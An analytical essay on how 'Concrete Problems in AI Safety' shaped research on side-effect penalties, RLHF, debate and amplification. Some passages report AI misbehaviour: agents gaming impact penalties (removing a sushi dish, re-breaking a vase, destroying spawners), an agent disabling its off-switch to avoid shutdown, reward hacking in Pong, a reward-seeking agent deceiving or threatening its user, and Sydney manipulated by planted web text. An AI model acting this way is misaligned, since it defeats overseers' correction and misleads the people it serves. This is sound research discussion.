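Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute began writing about "reduced impact" in 2012. His post *The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed* starts from an imaginary AI that fills the universe with paper clips. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) looks for a general definition of low impact that would keep even a powerful AI with a dangerous goal from changing the world much. One of its ideas is to compare the world with one in which nobody ever switched the AI on. Most of the paper's content probably predates the agenda, since its title page is dated 2015 and Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017) introduces it as a write-up of various ideas.

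Armstrong wrote about machines that did not exist and offered arguments rather than experiments. A machine-learning researcher in 2015 would have found no test environment, no results to improve on and no penalty ready to add to an agent's reward.

### The agenda's proposals and objections

Amodei and colleagues thought side effects deserved a general solution because some, such as knocking over furniture, are bad in almost any task. They also expected random changes to do harm on average, since people have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Their main proposal was to penalise the agent for changing its environment, which requires a formula for "change".

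The simplest penalty for side effects measures the distance between the present state and the starting state. An agent with this penalty would resist all change, including natural processes and the actions of other people. A better penalty compares the present state with what would have happened if the agent had followed a passive policy, such as standing still. But standing still isn't always harmless, for example if a robot is carrying a heavy box. The designer could instead use a policy already known to be safe, but would have to find one. Any of these penalties also depends on how the designer describes the world. A spinning fan could count as a constant feature of a room or as something that changes all the time.

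Another proposal was to penalise influence, so that a cleaning robot would not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it did not plan to spill the water. One existing measure of influence is empowerment, which in the simplest case is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can reliably bring about. An agent with a single button that cuts the power to a million homes can bring about two outcomes, so its empowerment is 1 bit. An agent that can switch ten desk lamps on or off separately can bring about 1,024 outcomes, so its empowerment is 10 bits. A penalty on empowerment would treat the lamps as ten times worse than the button. It could also reward an agent for smashing a vase, because the agent can no longer smash it afterwards.

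Amodei and colleagues also suggested learning a penalty from many tasks, and having the agent work out what people want. They thought practical systems that could infer what people want were still a long way off. Most later research used the formula for measuring change and tried to overcome the objections to it.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divided the problem into two choices. The designer picks a baseline, which is the state to compare with, and a measure of how far the current state deviates from it. At each step the agent receives

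task reward − β × deviation from the baseline,

where β sets the strength of the penalty.

A revised version of the paper shows how a poor baseline creates bad incentives. In one small grid environment, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish towards a customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt so that nobody eats it. In another, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the vase would be broken, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to reduce its penalty.

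The "stepwise" baseline avoids both problems by comparing the current state only with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at the latest step. On its own, this comparison misses delayed damage, such as a vase that breaks some time after the agent puts it on a conveyor belt. The method therefore also simulates how the following steps would go if the agent did nothing more.

For the deviation, Krakovna and colleagues measured how many options the agent had destroyed. Let R(x, s) be 1 if the agent can get from state x to state s, and 0 if it can't. The relative reachability penalty is

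the average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0).

In a more fine-grained version, R is smaller the more steps the agent needs, so breaking a vase that takes an hour to mend still counts as a partial loss.

Their box environment, which comes from AI Safety Gridworlds, shows why the size of the loss matters. A box blocks the way to a goal. The agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each move. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck. A longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still move it. Either way, the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact starting arrangement. A penalty based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline is therefore the same for both routes.

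The remaining numbers are invented. Say the short route takes 5 moves and the long one 7, and there are 100 states that the agent could reach if it left the box alone. Pushing the box into the corner puts 60 of them out of reach, and pushing it to the right puts 10 out of reach. With β = 10, and each push penalised once, the totals are:

| Route | No penalty | Penalty for losing the baseline state | Relative reachability penalty |
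|---|---|---|---|
| Box into the corner | 45 | 35 | 39 |
| Box to the right | 43 | 33 | 42 |

Only relative reachability makes the careful route best, and only when β is between 4 and 430. Below that range, the penalty is too weak to outweigh the two extra moves. Above it, even the careful route scores less than zero, so an agent that can score zero by standing still will do so.

Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple agent for 10,000 episodes with each combination of baseline and measure, and scored its behaviour from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (best). In the box environment, the cruder measure scored 0 with every baseline, while relative reachability scored close to 1. Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline did well in all three environments. However, they chose each β by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on a measure of safety hidden from the agent. A designer who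 already had such a measure could put it in the reward and would not need the penalty.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions unrelated to its task. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could earn if it took action a in state s and from then on pursued only that goal. In its simplest form, the agent's new reward is

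R(s, a) − λ × the average over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|.

The penalty is therefore λ times the average change in the agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing. Spilling paint makes it harder to achieve any goal that needs a clean floor. If the auxiliary goals include enough goals like this, an agent that protects its ability to achieve them will probably also protect whatever the designer forgot to mention.

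AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues were thinking of an agent that people are about to switch off. If the agent hid, it would be far more able to pursue its goals than if it let them switch it off, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. But AUP also penalises the agent for changes that people would welcome.

The off-switch also shows how a one-step comparison can fail. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, and the discount factor is 0.996. Staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996), or 250. If the agent disables the switch now, it keeps the 250. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, which is worth 249. The penalty is based on this difference of 1, although the agent would get almost nothing if it were switched off. Turner and colleagues fixed this by simulating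 several steps of inaction after each choice.

They tested AUP in five grid environments with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. The full version, which planned ahead with a perfect model of the environment, achieved the best result in all five. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test. The original form of relative reachability failed both that test and the one with the rescued vase. In the box environment, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect.

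These experiments divided the penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals. Reaching the main goal ended the episode and reduced that ability to zero, so the full penalty of λ applied. With λ set to 0.67, as it was here, the agent kept 0.33 of its reward. With any λ above 1, it never finished the task.

### SafeLife

A grid with a few dozen states is a poor model of a busy office. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a harder test on Conway's Game of Life, a grid where a live cell survives if it has two or three living neighbours and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. One careless step can start a chain of changes across the board. The agent earns points for building patterns on blue squares or removing red cells. The levels also contain green patterns, which break easily and don't affect the agent's score.

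Wainwright and Eckersley measured side effects by letting each randomly generated level run on with and without the agent's actions and comparing where the green cells usually were. Their agents were trained only for reward and learned the tasks within two million steps. Side effects fell by 30 to 50 percent early in training, as the agents stopped wandering, and then hardly fell further.

They also tried the penalty for departing from the starting state. It helped somewhat on levels where nothing else moved. On levels with "spawners", which keep creating new cells at random, an agent with the penalty preferred to destroy the spawners rather than let the board change. Amodei and colleagues had predicted this behaviour three years earlier.

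In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tested AUP on SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the board into one number. That number served as the auxiliary reward, although it had no intended meaning. The comparison below is between this agent and an ordinary one that used the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

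| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Removing patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Building patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building patterns, with spawners | 39% | 11% higher |

These are good results for a penalty based on an almost arbitrary number, but they are uneven. On the second and third tasks, where nothing moved by itself, the crude starting-state penalty prevented more damage than AUP, though with some loss of reward. On tasks with spawners, agents trained with the starting-state penalty usually earned no reward. Turner and colleagues could not explain why four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, when more goals had helped in the small grids. In the main experiment, they tested the agents on the same eight levels used for training, whereas the agenda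 had asked for a new obstacle course in every episode. In a further experiment of that kind, AUP still caused fewer side effects than ordinary training.

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also used SafeLife, because earlier methods had mostly been tested in simple grids. SafeLife is a grid too, though it has billions of states. Amodei and colleagues had hoped researchers would move from toy environments to real ones, but none of these experiments used a real one.

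### Where the researchers found the problem

Krakovna and colleagues cite the agenda in the first sentence of their paper on reachability, for the importance of avoiding side effects. Their first example, an agent that must carry a box across a room without breaking vases, is nearly the same as the agenda's. They examine the two baselines that Amodei and colleagues discussed and add a third. Turner and colleagues quote two sentences from the agenda in their introduction, discuss its proposal about empowerment, and compare AUP with relative reachability throughout.

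Later papers refer to the agenda less directly. Wainwright and Eckersley cite it as a survey of safety problems and take their way of measuring side effects from Krakovna's group, though SafeLife closely resembles the agenda's proposed experiment with a room full of vases. The 2020 paper on AUP doesn't cite the agenda and describes side effects as a version of the frame problem. By then a researcher could learn about the subject from Krakovna's and Turner's papers.

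This is stronger evidence of influence than the citations in research on safe exploration or adversarial examples. Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper on overconfidence also took its framing from the agenda, but engineers already wanted reliable confidence estimates. In 2018, no company was losing money because its agents caused side effects such as broken vases.

Still, Krakovna's group could have come to the problem without the agenda. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, she credited Armstrong and Levinstein with introducing the comparison with inaction. Her co-author Laurent Orseau had written a paper with Armstrong in 2016 on agents that people can safely interrupt. Krakovna was interested in AI risk well before the agenda, having co-founded the Future of Life Institute as a doctoral student. For the same problem, her paper also cites a second 2016 agenda, from the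 Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Armstrong was affiliated with that institute as well. He may even have influenced "Concrete Problems", since in his post on reduced impact he thanks Paul Christiano, who co-wrote it, for help.

Without "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", somebody in this small circle, most likely a safety researcher at DeepMind, would probably still have turned reduced impact into a penalty for RL agents. A delay of one to three years seems plausible. Turner's work and SafeLife both built on Krakovna's, so they would have come later too. The paper seems to have affected research on side effects more than research on safe exploration, robustness or reward hacking, though the side effects literature is much smaller.

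### Doubts about impact measures

How much such a delay matters depends on the value of the research, and some of the people closest to it had doubts. Turner listed reasons for pessimism, some his own and others that he thought an intelligent critic could reasonably raise. One was that a perfect impact measure would not tell anyone how to give an AI good values. Another was that the penalty takes computing time and makes the agent less useful, so competitors have a reason to weaken it or leave it out, and one careless developer could be enough to cause a disaster. An agent might also miss the consequences of its actions if it can't predict them about as well as a person.

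Christiano, who had co-written the agenda, raised a deeper objection. He expected people to lose control gradually, as AI systems made the world change faster and become harder to understand. People would want AI to help them through this by designing agreements or improving institutions. Such help has a large impact when it works, and a measure of impact can't distinguish it from harmful changes. He thought people would need low-impact AI if they had agreed not to transform the world and worried about doing so by accident, but he considered that situation unlikely.

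Krakovna told AXRP that the research was worth doing partly because many imagined catastrophes are side effects. An AI that turns the Earth into paper clips, for example, destroys it while pursuing another goal. Because human values are complicated, she said, it might be easier to teach an agent to avoid large disruptions than to teach it everything people want. But she also thought that no impact measure could be both useful and independent of human values. She cited Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Whether the spill matters depends on whether the bucket held ordinary water or something special, so counting reachable states isn't enough to tell whether it matters.

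If the measure needs information about human preferences, it loses much of its advantage over learning those preferences directly. Krakovna wasn't certain about this, but suggested that a separate penalty would at least make the agent's reward easier for people to inspect. She also said that "doing nothing" has no clear meaning outside toy environments. Two years later, *Low impact agency* (2023) still listed defining low impact as an unsolved problem.

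### Common sense from language models

Language models give another reason to think the problem has changed. Amodei and colleagues wrote that a designer really wants an agent to do its task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". In 2016 an RL agent typically started with no knowledge of vases or the people who own them, and a formula that counted lost options substituted for that knowledge. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing can usually state that people don't want their vases broken, and it can distinguish ordinary water from a rare chemical. On this argument, general progress in AI supplied most of what impact measures were meant to provide, and would have done so without the agenda.

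However, a system that can identify an action as harmful may still take it. If training rewards a software agent only for finishing its task, it may learn to disregard whatever the reward leaves out, which was the agenda's original point. A language model in the position of Weld and Etzioni's softbot could explain why nobody should delete the only copy of a paper, but might still not check for a backup when it needs disk space. A separate penalty or a fixed rule could catch the mistake without relying on the agent's judgement. In this case, the rule could be as simple as the one from 1994 and would not need a general theory of impact.

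Research on general penalties has nevertheless continued. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) starts from AUP but allows any scoring function in place of the auxiliary goals' Q-values. It also adjusts λ while the system is running, whereas earlier researchers set it by trial and error. It does this using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that can guarantee a limit on the rate of errors without a detailed model of their cause. Here, the guarantee covers the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. A designer could in principle combine the two approaches by taking the score from a language model's judgement of how much harm an action would do.

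## Scalable oversight: the paper's effect and its authors' effect

The main research on side effects came from people who had read the agenda but not written it, whereas two of the agenda's authors, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, co-wrote the best-known successor on scalable oversight, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. In that paper, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on people's judgements of short video clips. OpenAI later used the same basic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train ChatGPT. If RLHF depended on the agenda, the agenda's counterfactual impact would be very large, but Christiano and Amodei might have done this work anyway.

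### A reward the agent rarely sees

Amodei and colleagues suggested judging a cleaning robot by how happy its user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. No user has time to do that for every training episode. A designer could instead use a quick check for visible dirt, but the robot could pass it by sweeping the dirt under a rug.

For scalable oversight, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mainly proposed studying semi-supervised RL, in which the agent sees its reward in only a small fraction of episodes, although its performance in all of them counts. These episodes might be selected at random, or the agent might choose when to request its reward. Suppose an ordinary agent needs 10,000 episodes to learn a game. If it sees its reward in one episode out of ten and ignores the others, it will need about 100,000. A better agent might learn from a few hundred rewards that the number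 in the corner of the screen predicts them. It could then estimate the missing rewards, and might need little more than 10,000 episodes.

The proposed experiments became harder in stages, from balancing a pole or swinging up a pendulum, to playing Atari games, to a task with a more complex reward, such as making a robot walk. If the agent learned efficiently enough, a person could supply the rewards directly. Amodei and colleagues expected a good method to be useful for RL in general, regardless of its value for safety, so other researchers also had a reason to look for one. Roboticists, for example, can often measure a robot's success in a laboratory but not in a customer's home.

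The agenda's two other suggestions were to let people state general facts about good behaviour instead of judging single cases, and to use hierarchical RL, in which a top-level agent gives sub-agents tasks and rewards them for finishing. The top-level agent takes few actions, so it can learn from few rewards.

### Learning from human judgement before 2016

Researchers had been training agents on human judgement for years before 2016. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, in which a person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval. The agent learns to predict this feedback and chooses the actions with the highest predicted approval. In 2011 Patrick Pilarski and colleagues had a person train the controller of a prosthesis that responds to muscle signals.

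It can be hard to give consistent scores, so in another group of methods, called preference-based RL, people choose the better of two attempts. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag published a version in 2011 and improved it in 2012 and 2014. Their program learned a reward function from people's choices, then looked for behaviour that would earn a high reward. According to Christiano and colleagues, it worked on small problems and on machines with four degrees of freedom, and it relied on features that a programmer had chosen by hand. For instance, the programmer might choose speed and distance, and the program would only have to learn how much weight to give each.

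In 2012 Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli asked about pieces of behaviour instead of whole attempts, but a statistical model supplied the answers in their experiments, so they didn't test the method with real people. Akrour's 2012 method already used active learning, in which the program chooses which questions to ask. In 2014 Christian Daniel and colleagues used it for a robot that asked for a person's rating when it was uncertain about the reward. Amodei and colleagues cited this work as a version of their own proposal in which the reward comes directly from a human.

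By 2013 Christian Wirth and Johannes Fürnkranz had published a preliminary survey of the field, and Wirth and colleagues published a full one in 2017. In 2012 Hiroaki Sugiyama and colleagues had even published a method for controlling a dialogue system with a reward learned from preferences. As with safe exploration, the earlier work did not use deep neural networks, and without them there was no evidence that the method could handle a difficult task.

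### Christiano's essays

Christiano had been planning to work on scalable oversight before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he dates his first post on the subject to 2015. "Concrete Problems" took much of its discussion of semi-supervised RL from one of a series of essays he wrote on a blog called AI Control.

He used the word "scalable" differently from the agenda. In *Scalable AI control*, a scalable technique is one that keeps working as AI systems become more capable. His example of a technique that doesn't scale is a button the user presses to reward an RL agent. The button might work well for a weak agent. But an agent that plans parties better than its user would learn to produce plans that look good to the user, which may not be the best plans. It might also deceive or threaten the user to get more reward. The agenda's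 version of the problem was mostly about the time it takes to judge the robot's work. It assumed that somebody could judge the work correctly given enough time.

Another essay, *Efficient feedback*, outlines RLHF. Christiano imagined a system that answers questions in ordinary language. Engineers usually trained such systems to copy answers written by people, but a system trained this way won't learn to outperform people where it could, or to admit ignorance instead of guessing. He proposed having people rate the system's own answers. Because ratings are expensive, he would train an "evaluator" to predict them and, at the same time, use the evaluator to train the system. He wasn't sure whether the evaluator should score each answer or compare several, but he noted that scores would need constant adjustment as the answers improved. He also wanted to collect ratings where they would be most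 informative.

Nearly every part of the 2017 method is in that outline. In *Research directions in AI control*, he listed efficient use of human feedback among four promising directions and wrote that he would "probably be doing work in one or more of these directions soon". The Future of Life Institute was supporting this research through a grant with a 2015 number.

### Two clips at a time

The method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* uses two neural networks, a policy that controls the agent and a reward predictor that estimates what people want. Three processes run at the same time:

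1. The agent acts, and an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the predicted reward.
2. The program cuts pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person, who picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. The reward predictor learns from all the comparisons collected so far.

The third process needs a formula that connects rewards with choices. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total predicted reward over each clip. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

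P(1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)].

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn paired comparisons into scores. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings gives each player's chance of winning.

Suppose the predictor gives clip 1 a total reward of 3 and clip 2 a total of 1. The formula then gives clip 1 an 88 percent chance of being preferred. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's choice. If the person picks clip 1, this loss is 0.13, and the predictor hardly changes. If the person picks clip 2, the loss is 2.13, and the predictor moves the two totals closer together or reverses their order. After many such corrections, the predictor gives high rewards to behaviour that people like.

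People sometimes press the wrong key, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was random. This assumption lowers the probability for clip 1 in the example from 88 to 84 percent. It also keeps every prediction at or below 95 percent, so a single mistaken answer can't have a huge effect.

To choose the questions, they trained three reward predictors on different random samples of the comparisons. They generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed and picked the pairs for which the predictions varied most. This was a rough method, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

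### What an hour of feedback achieved

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. They hid the true reward from the agent and used it only to measure performance. Contractors received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and typically took three to five seconds to answer a question. Each task took between half an hour and five hours of their time. People judged less than 1 percent of what the agent did, and the abstract of the conference proceedings version puts the figure at about 0.1 percent.

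With 700 comparisons, the robots did almost as well as robots trained on the true reward. In some cases, human feedback even helped. A four-legged robot learned faster from contractors, who had been asked to prefer clips in which it stood upright, than from simulated answers based on the true reward. In Enduro, a driving game, the usual algorithm rarely passes another car by accident, so it rarely receives the points it could learn from. People rewarded any progress towards passing, which was a form of reward shaping.

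The Atari results were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent learned most of the games to some degree, but in Qbert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Christiano and colleagues also ran each human-feedback experiment only once, and one of the researchers supplied the feedback for two of the robotics tasks. These results show that the method can work on large problems but give only a rough idea of how reliably.

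The most striking demonstrations had no true reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. People can recognise a good backflip, but it isn't clear how anybody would write a formula that rewards one.

One test produced an example of reward hacking. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning of training, the predictor learned only part of the true reward. In Pong, agents trained on it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless repeating rallies. New comparisons during training prevent this, because people see what the agent has started to do and can rate it lower.

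### A close match with little evidential value

The experiments in Christiano and colleagues' paper follow the agenda's suggestions almost step by step. They include a pendulum task, Atari games and robot locomotion. A person provides the reward, and a program chooses what to ask them. The main differences are that the agent never sees the true reward, even occasionally, and that people compare clips instead of giving scores.

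Christiano's earlier essays explain the match between these experiments and the agenda just as well as the agenda's influence would. He wrote the essay that the agenda drew on, and two of his other essays had already covered comparisons, active learning and the reward predictor. The match would be strong evidence of the agenda's influence if strangers had published the experiments. The agenda isn't needed to explain the choice of test tasks either, since Atari games and simulated robots were the standard tests for deep RL.

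The 2017 paper cites the agenda for two points, the general worry about agents with the wrong objective and the strange behaviour in Pong. For the first, it also cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and an article by Stuart Russell. It credits Akrour's group with the basic approach of its method and Wilson's group with the way of asking for feedback.

Christiano's recollections also suggest that Amodei influenced the project personally. When Christiano started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, he considered using only simulated feedback to show that an agent could learn from a practical amount of it. Amodei, his manager, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more compelling. Using human feedback probably did a good deal for the resulting paper's reputation.

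The agenda may have mattered more to people outside OpenAI. At a workshop in 2016, David Krueger, Jan Leike and two colleagues presented work on agents that are penalized for observing their reward. This is very close to the version of semi-supervised RL in which the agent chooses when to ask for its reward. Krueger had commented on the agenda in detail. Leike then worked on the 2017 paper at DeepMind with Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, and DeepMind (2017) referred readers to the agenda in its announcement. Leike and Legg might have joined the collaboration partly because the agenda had made the problem familiar. But Legg is named in the agenda's acknowledgments, so he was already in contact with its authors.

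Later papers cite the agenda but don't rely on it much. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) cites it alongside the paper that supplied the method. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) names it as one of at least eight sources of problems and definitions, and another of those sources is by Christiano.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

Christiano wanted to use RLHF on language models next. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, who was developing language models at OpenAI, helped him build a prototype, but the models were then too weak for it to look promising. Christiano had hoped to finish a proper version in the first half of 2018. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and was even more convinced than Christiano that language was the right subject, started a larger team, which finished the project in 2019.

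After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team. In 2020 it published a version of the method that trained models to summarise text, and he considered the method nearly ready for use in products. Ryan Lowe led the work of applying it. At the start of 2022 this resulted in InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and ChatGPT followed in November.

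RLHF's progress depended on large language models and on engineers who could train them, and the agenda helped with neither. By 2020 OpenAI also had a commercial reason to continue, because customers wanted models that did what they asked. RLHF had drawbacks too, including the overoptimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured in 2022.

### Debate and amplification

RLHF solves only part of the problem, because the people giving feedback have to be able to tell good work from bad. Christiano's party planner would still learn to produce plans that only look good. In 2018 he and Amodei co-wrote papers on two possible remedies.

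In debate, which Irving proposed with Christiano and Amodei, two AI systems defend different answers and a person decides which has argued better. Suppose a company has 1,024 receipts and two systems disagree about the total. Each has to state its totals for the first half and the second half. They must disagree about at least one half, so the judge has them divide that half again. After ten divisions, a single receipt remains, and the judge can read it and catch a false total without adding anything up. Most real questions don't divide so neatly, and a wrong argument can still persuade the judge.

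In amplification, a person also splits a hard question into easier ones, AI assistants answer them and the person combines their answers. A model then learns to give the combined answer directly. This model becomes the assistant for harder questions, and the process repeats. Amplification somewhat resembles the agenda's suggestion about hierarchical RL, in which an agent also delegates parts of its task. But Christiano was interested in learning from expensive judgements before the agenda was published, and he later described RLHF as a step towards amplification.

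Both methods fit the meaning of "scalable" in Christiano's essay better than the agenda's, which concerned the cost of feedback. The term is also now used for work that isn't about feedback. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the 2026 paper on adjusting an impact penalty while a system runs, applies it to a method that would have come under side effects in the agenda.

### Christiano and Habryka on RLHF

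In early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Christiano defended his work on RLHF against critics who thought it had sped up dangerous AI. One of his arguments was that RLHF had made little commercial difference so far. He added that as it became more important, it also became "increasingly overdetermined that people would have done it".

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as about $10 billion of extra investment, and that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He also doubted that RLHF was overdetermined. He wrote that in the year and a half since GPT-3, no other capabilities-focused laboratory had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. The gap was actually about two and a half years, which helps his argument.

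However, DeepMind had announced Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, two months before ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence against Habryka than it looks, because he had asked for examples that didn't descend from Christiano's group. Sparrow descended from that group through Irving, who had moved to DeepMind and worked on the chatbot.

They also disagreed about how much RLHF had improved ChatGPT. Christiano thought training a model to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. Habryka replied that imitation gives developers less control, especially over what a model must not say. He later pointed to Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which he called economically unviable because it behaved so badly. He believed Microsoft had trained it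 without RLHF.

That belief rested on a guess by the writer Gwern Branwen. Sydney also read web pages during conversations, and users planted text on the web to manipulate it, which confounds the comparison with ChatGPT. Another commenter noted that Sydney repeated itself far more than other models trained without RLHF, which suggests that Microsoft had simply done the training poorly. The case is consistent with Habryka's view but doesn't establish it.

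In the argument about money, Christiano objected that if single events had effects as large as $10 billion, the effects of all the events that matter would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. A later comment corrected his arithmetic. The variances of independent influences add up, rather than their sizes, so a hundred influences of $10 billion each produce a typical swing of √(100 × 10²), or $100 billion, instead of $1,000 billion. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion, of which $10 billion is 2 to 5 percent. Christiano said he could probably agree with that figure.

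He roughly estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly into advanced AI and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Both estimates were guesses about the release of one product. RLHF was only one ingredient of ChatGPT, so its own effect should be smaller.

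### Removing the paper or removing the authors

Christiano's best example of someone else who would have developed RLHF was John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in RL and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Habryka found this unconvincing, partly because Schulman cared about safety too. Schulman also co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with five others, so the example may be evidence that RLHF would have been developed without the paper, but not that it would have been developed without the paper's authors.

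Without the agenda, Schulman would still have been at OpenAI with the same skills, and Christiano would still have had his essays, his grant and his stated plans. On this evidence, the 2017 paper would almost certainly have appeared anyway, within a few months of its actual date. The remaining doubt is whether Christiano and Amodei would have worked together. They were at different institutions when they wrote the agenda, and writing it may have helped bring Christiano to OpenAI. But that would be an effect of writing the agenda together, which they could have done without publishing it.

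If the six authors had never worked on AI at all, Schulman would not have been a second cause. The other candidates are less certain. James MacGlashan and colleagues posted a method for learning from human feedback in January 2017, five months before Christiano's group, but their agent learned only while a trainer was giving feedback. An Atari agent needs thousands of hours of experience, so nobody could have trained one that way. Akrour and Wirth already had the idea of learning a reward from comparisons. Either of them, or Leike or Legg at DeepMind, could have combined that idea with deep networks.

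Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to considered training on expensive human judgements impractical. If he is right, few people would have tried it soon. Without the authors, the first deep-learning version could plausibly have come one to three years later. The delay for language models might have been shorter, because after GPT-3 many companies wanted chatbots that behaved well. But the companies might instead have settled for imitation and other simpler methods, which Christiano thought was the most likely outcome without RLHF.

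Some invented probabilities show how much the distinction matters. Suppose half of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF, which is probably generous to Habryka's side. Suppose also that the chance of RLHF not being ready in time was 10 percent without the paper and 50 percent without its authors. Multiplying these figures by the upper estimate of each man gives the expected change in the arrival of powerful AI:

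| Effect of releasing ChatGPT | Due to the paper | Due to its authors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks (Christiano) | 1.4 days | 1 week |
| 16 weeks (Habryka) | 5.6 days | 4 weeks |

The authors' effect is five times the paper's in both rows because the percentages used are 50 and 10. The records of Christiano's plans suggest that 10 percent is too high for the paper, so the real ratio could be much larger. Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

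### Whether an earlier RLHF was a benefit

One commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it had done neither good nor harm. Christiano replied that "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that most effects in science are of this kind. Developing RLHF sooner could still be good or bad.

Christiano thought work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was good because researchers need to solve basic problems before they can study harder ones. In 2017, anyone who worried that an AI might deceive its human judges had no system trained on human judgement to experiment with. Debate, amplification and related proposals all involve learning a reward from a judge who can be consulted only sparingly, so the engineering for RLHF would carry over to them. Researchers could also use a working system to find out which of the feared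 problems were real.

Christiano's critics replied that RLHF makes AI more useful and therefore more profitable, which attracts investment and leaves less time to prepare. Some added that it hides bad behaviour without removing the cause, so developers feel safer than they should. To the first point, he answered that holding back a useful method mostly delays progress, which then arrives more suddenly. To the second, he said that developers without RLHF would cover up the same problems with cruder fixes. Both answers are plausible, but he supported neither with measurements, and the first depends on how quickly companies would have caught up.

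The formula for a delay weights every year equally, which is doubtful here. Christiano had expected debate and similar methods to start working on one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but by his own account they needed models about a hundred times larger. He considered this the most compelling argument against the value of his early work. Researchers could have spent those years on methods that suited small models and taken up RLHF once larger models existed.

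## The list itself: earlier lists, new names and later use

Most of the research on the five problems would have gone ahead without the 2016 agenda. But "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also put the problems on one list, sorted them and named them, which could have had an effect of its own. A roboticist and a speech researcher, for instance, might learn from such a list that they were working on parts of the same subject. How much the list added depends on which lists already existed and on how later authors used this one.

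### The 2015 letter and its priorities

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on the future of AI and published an open letter, which more than 8,000 people eventually signed. The letter called for research on how to gain the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) gave the details in an accompanying document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which they wrote with input from people at the conference. *AI Magazine* printed it in 2015, and the preprint followed in 2016.

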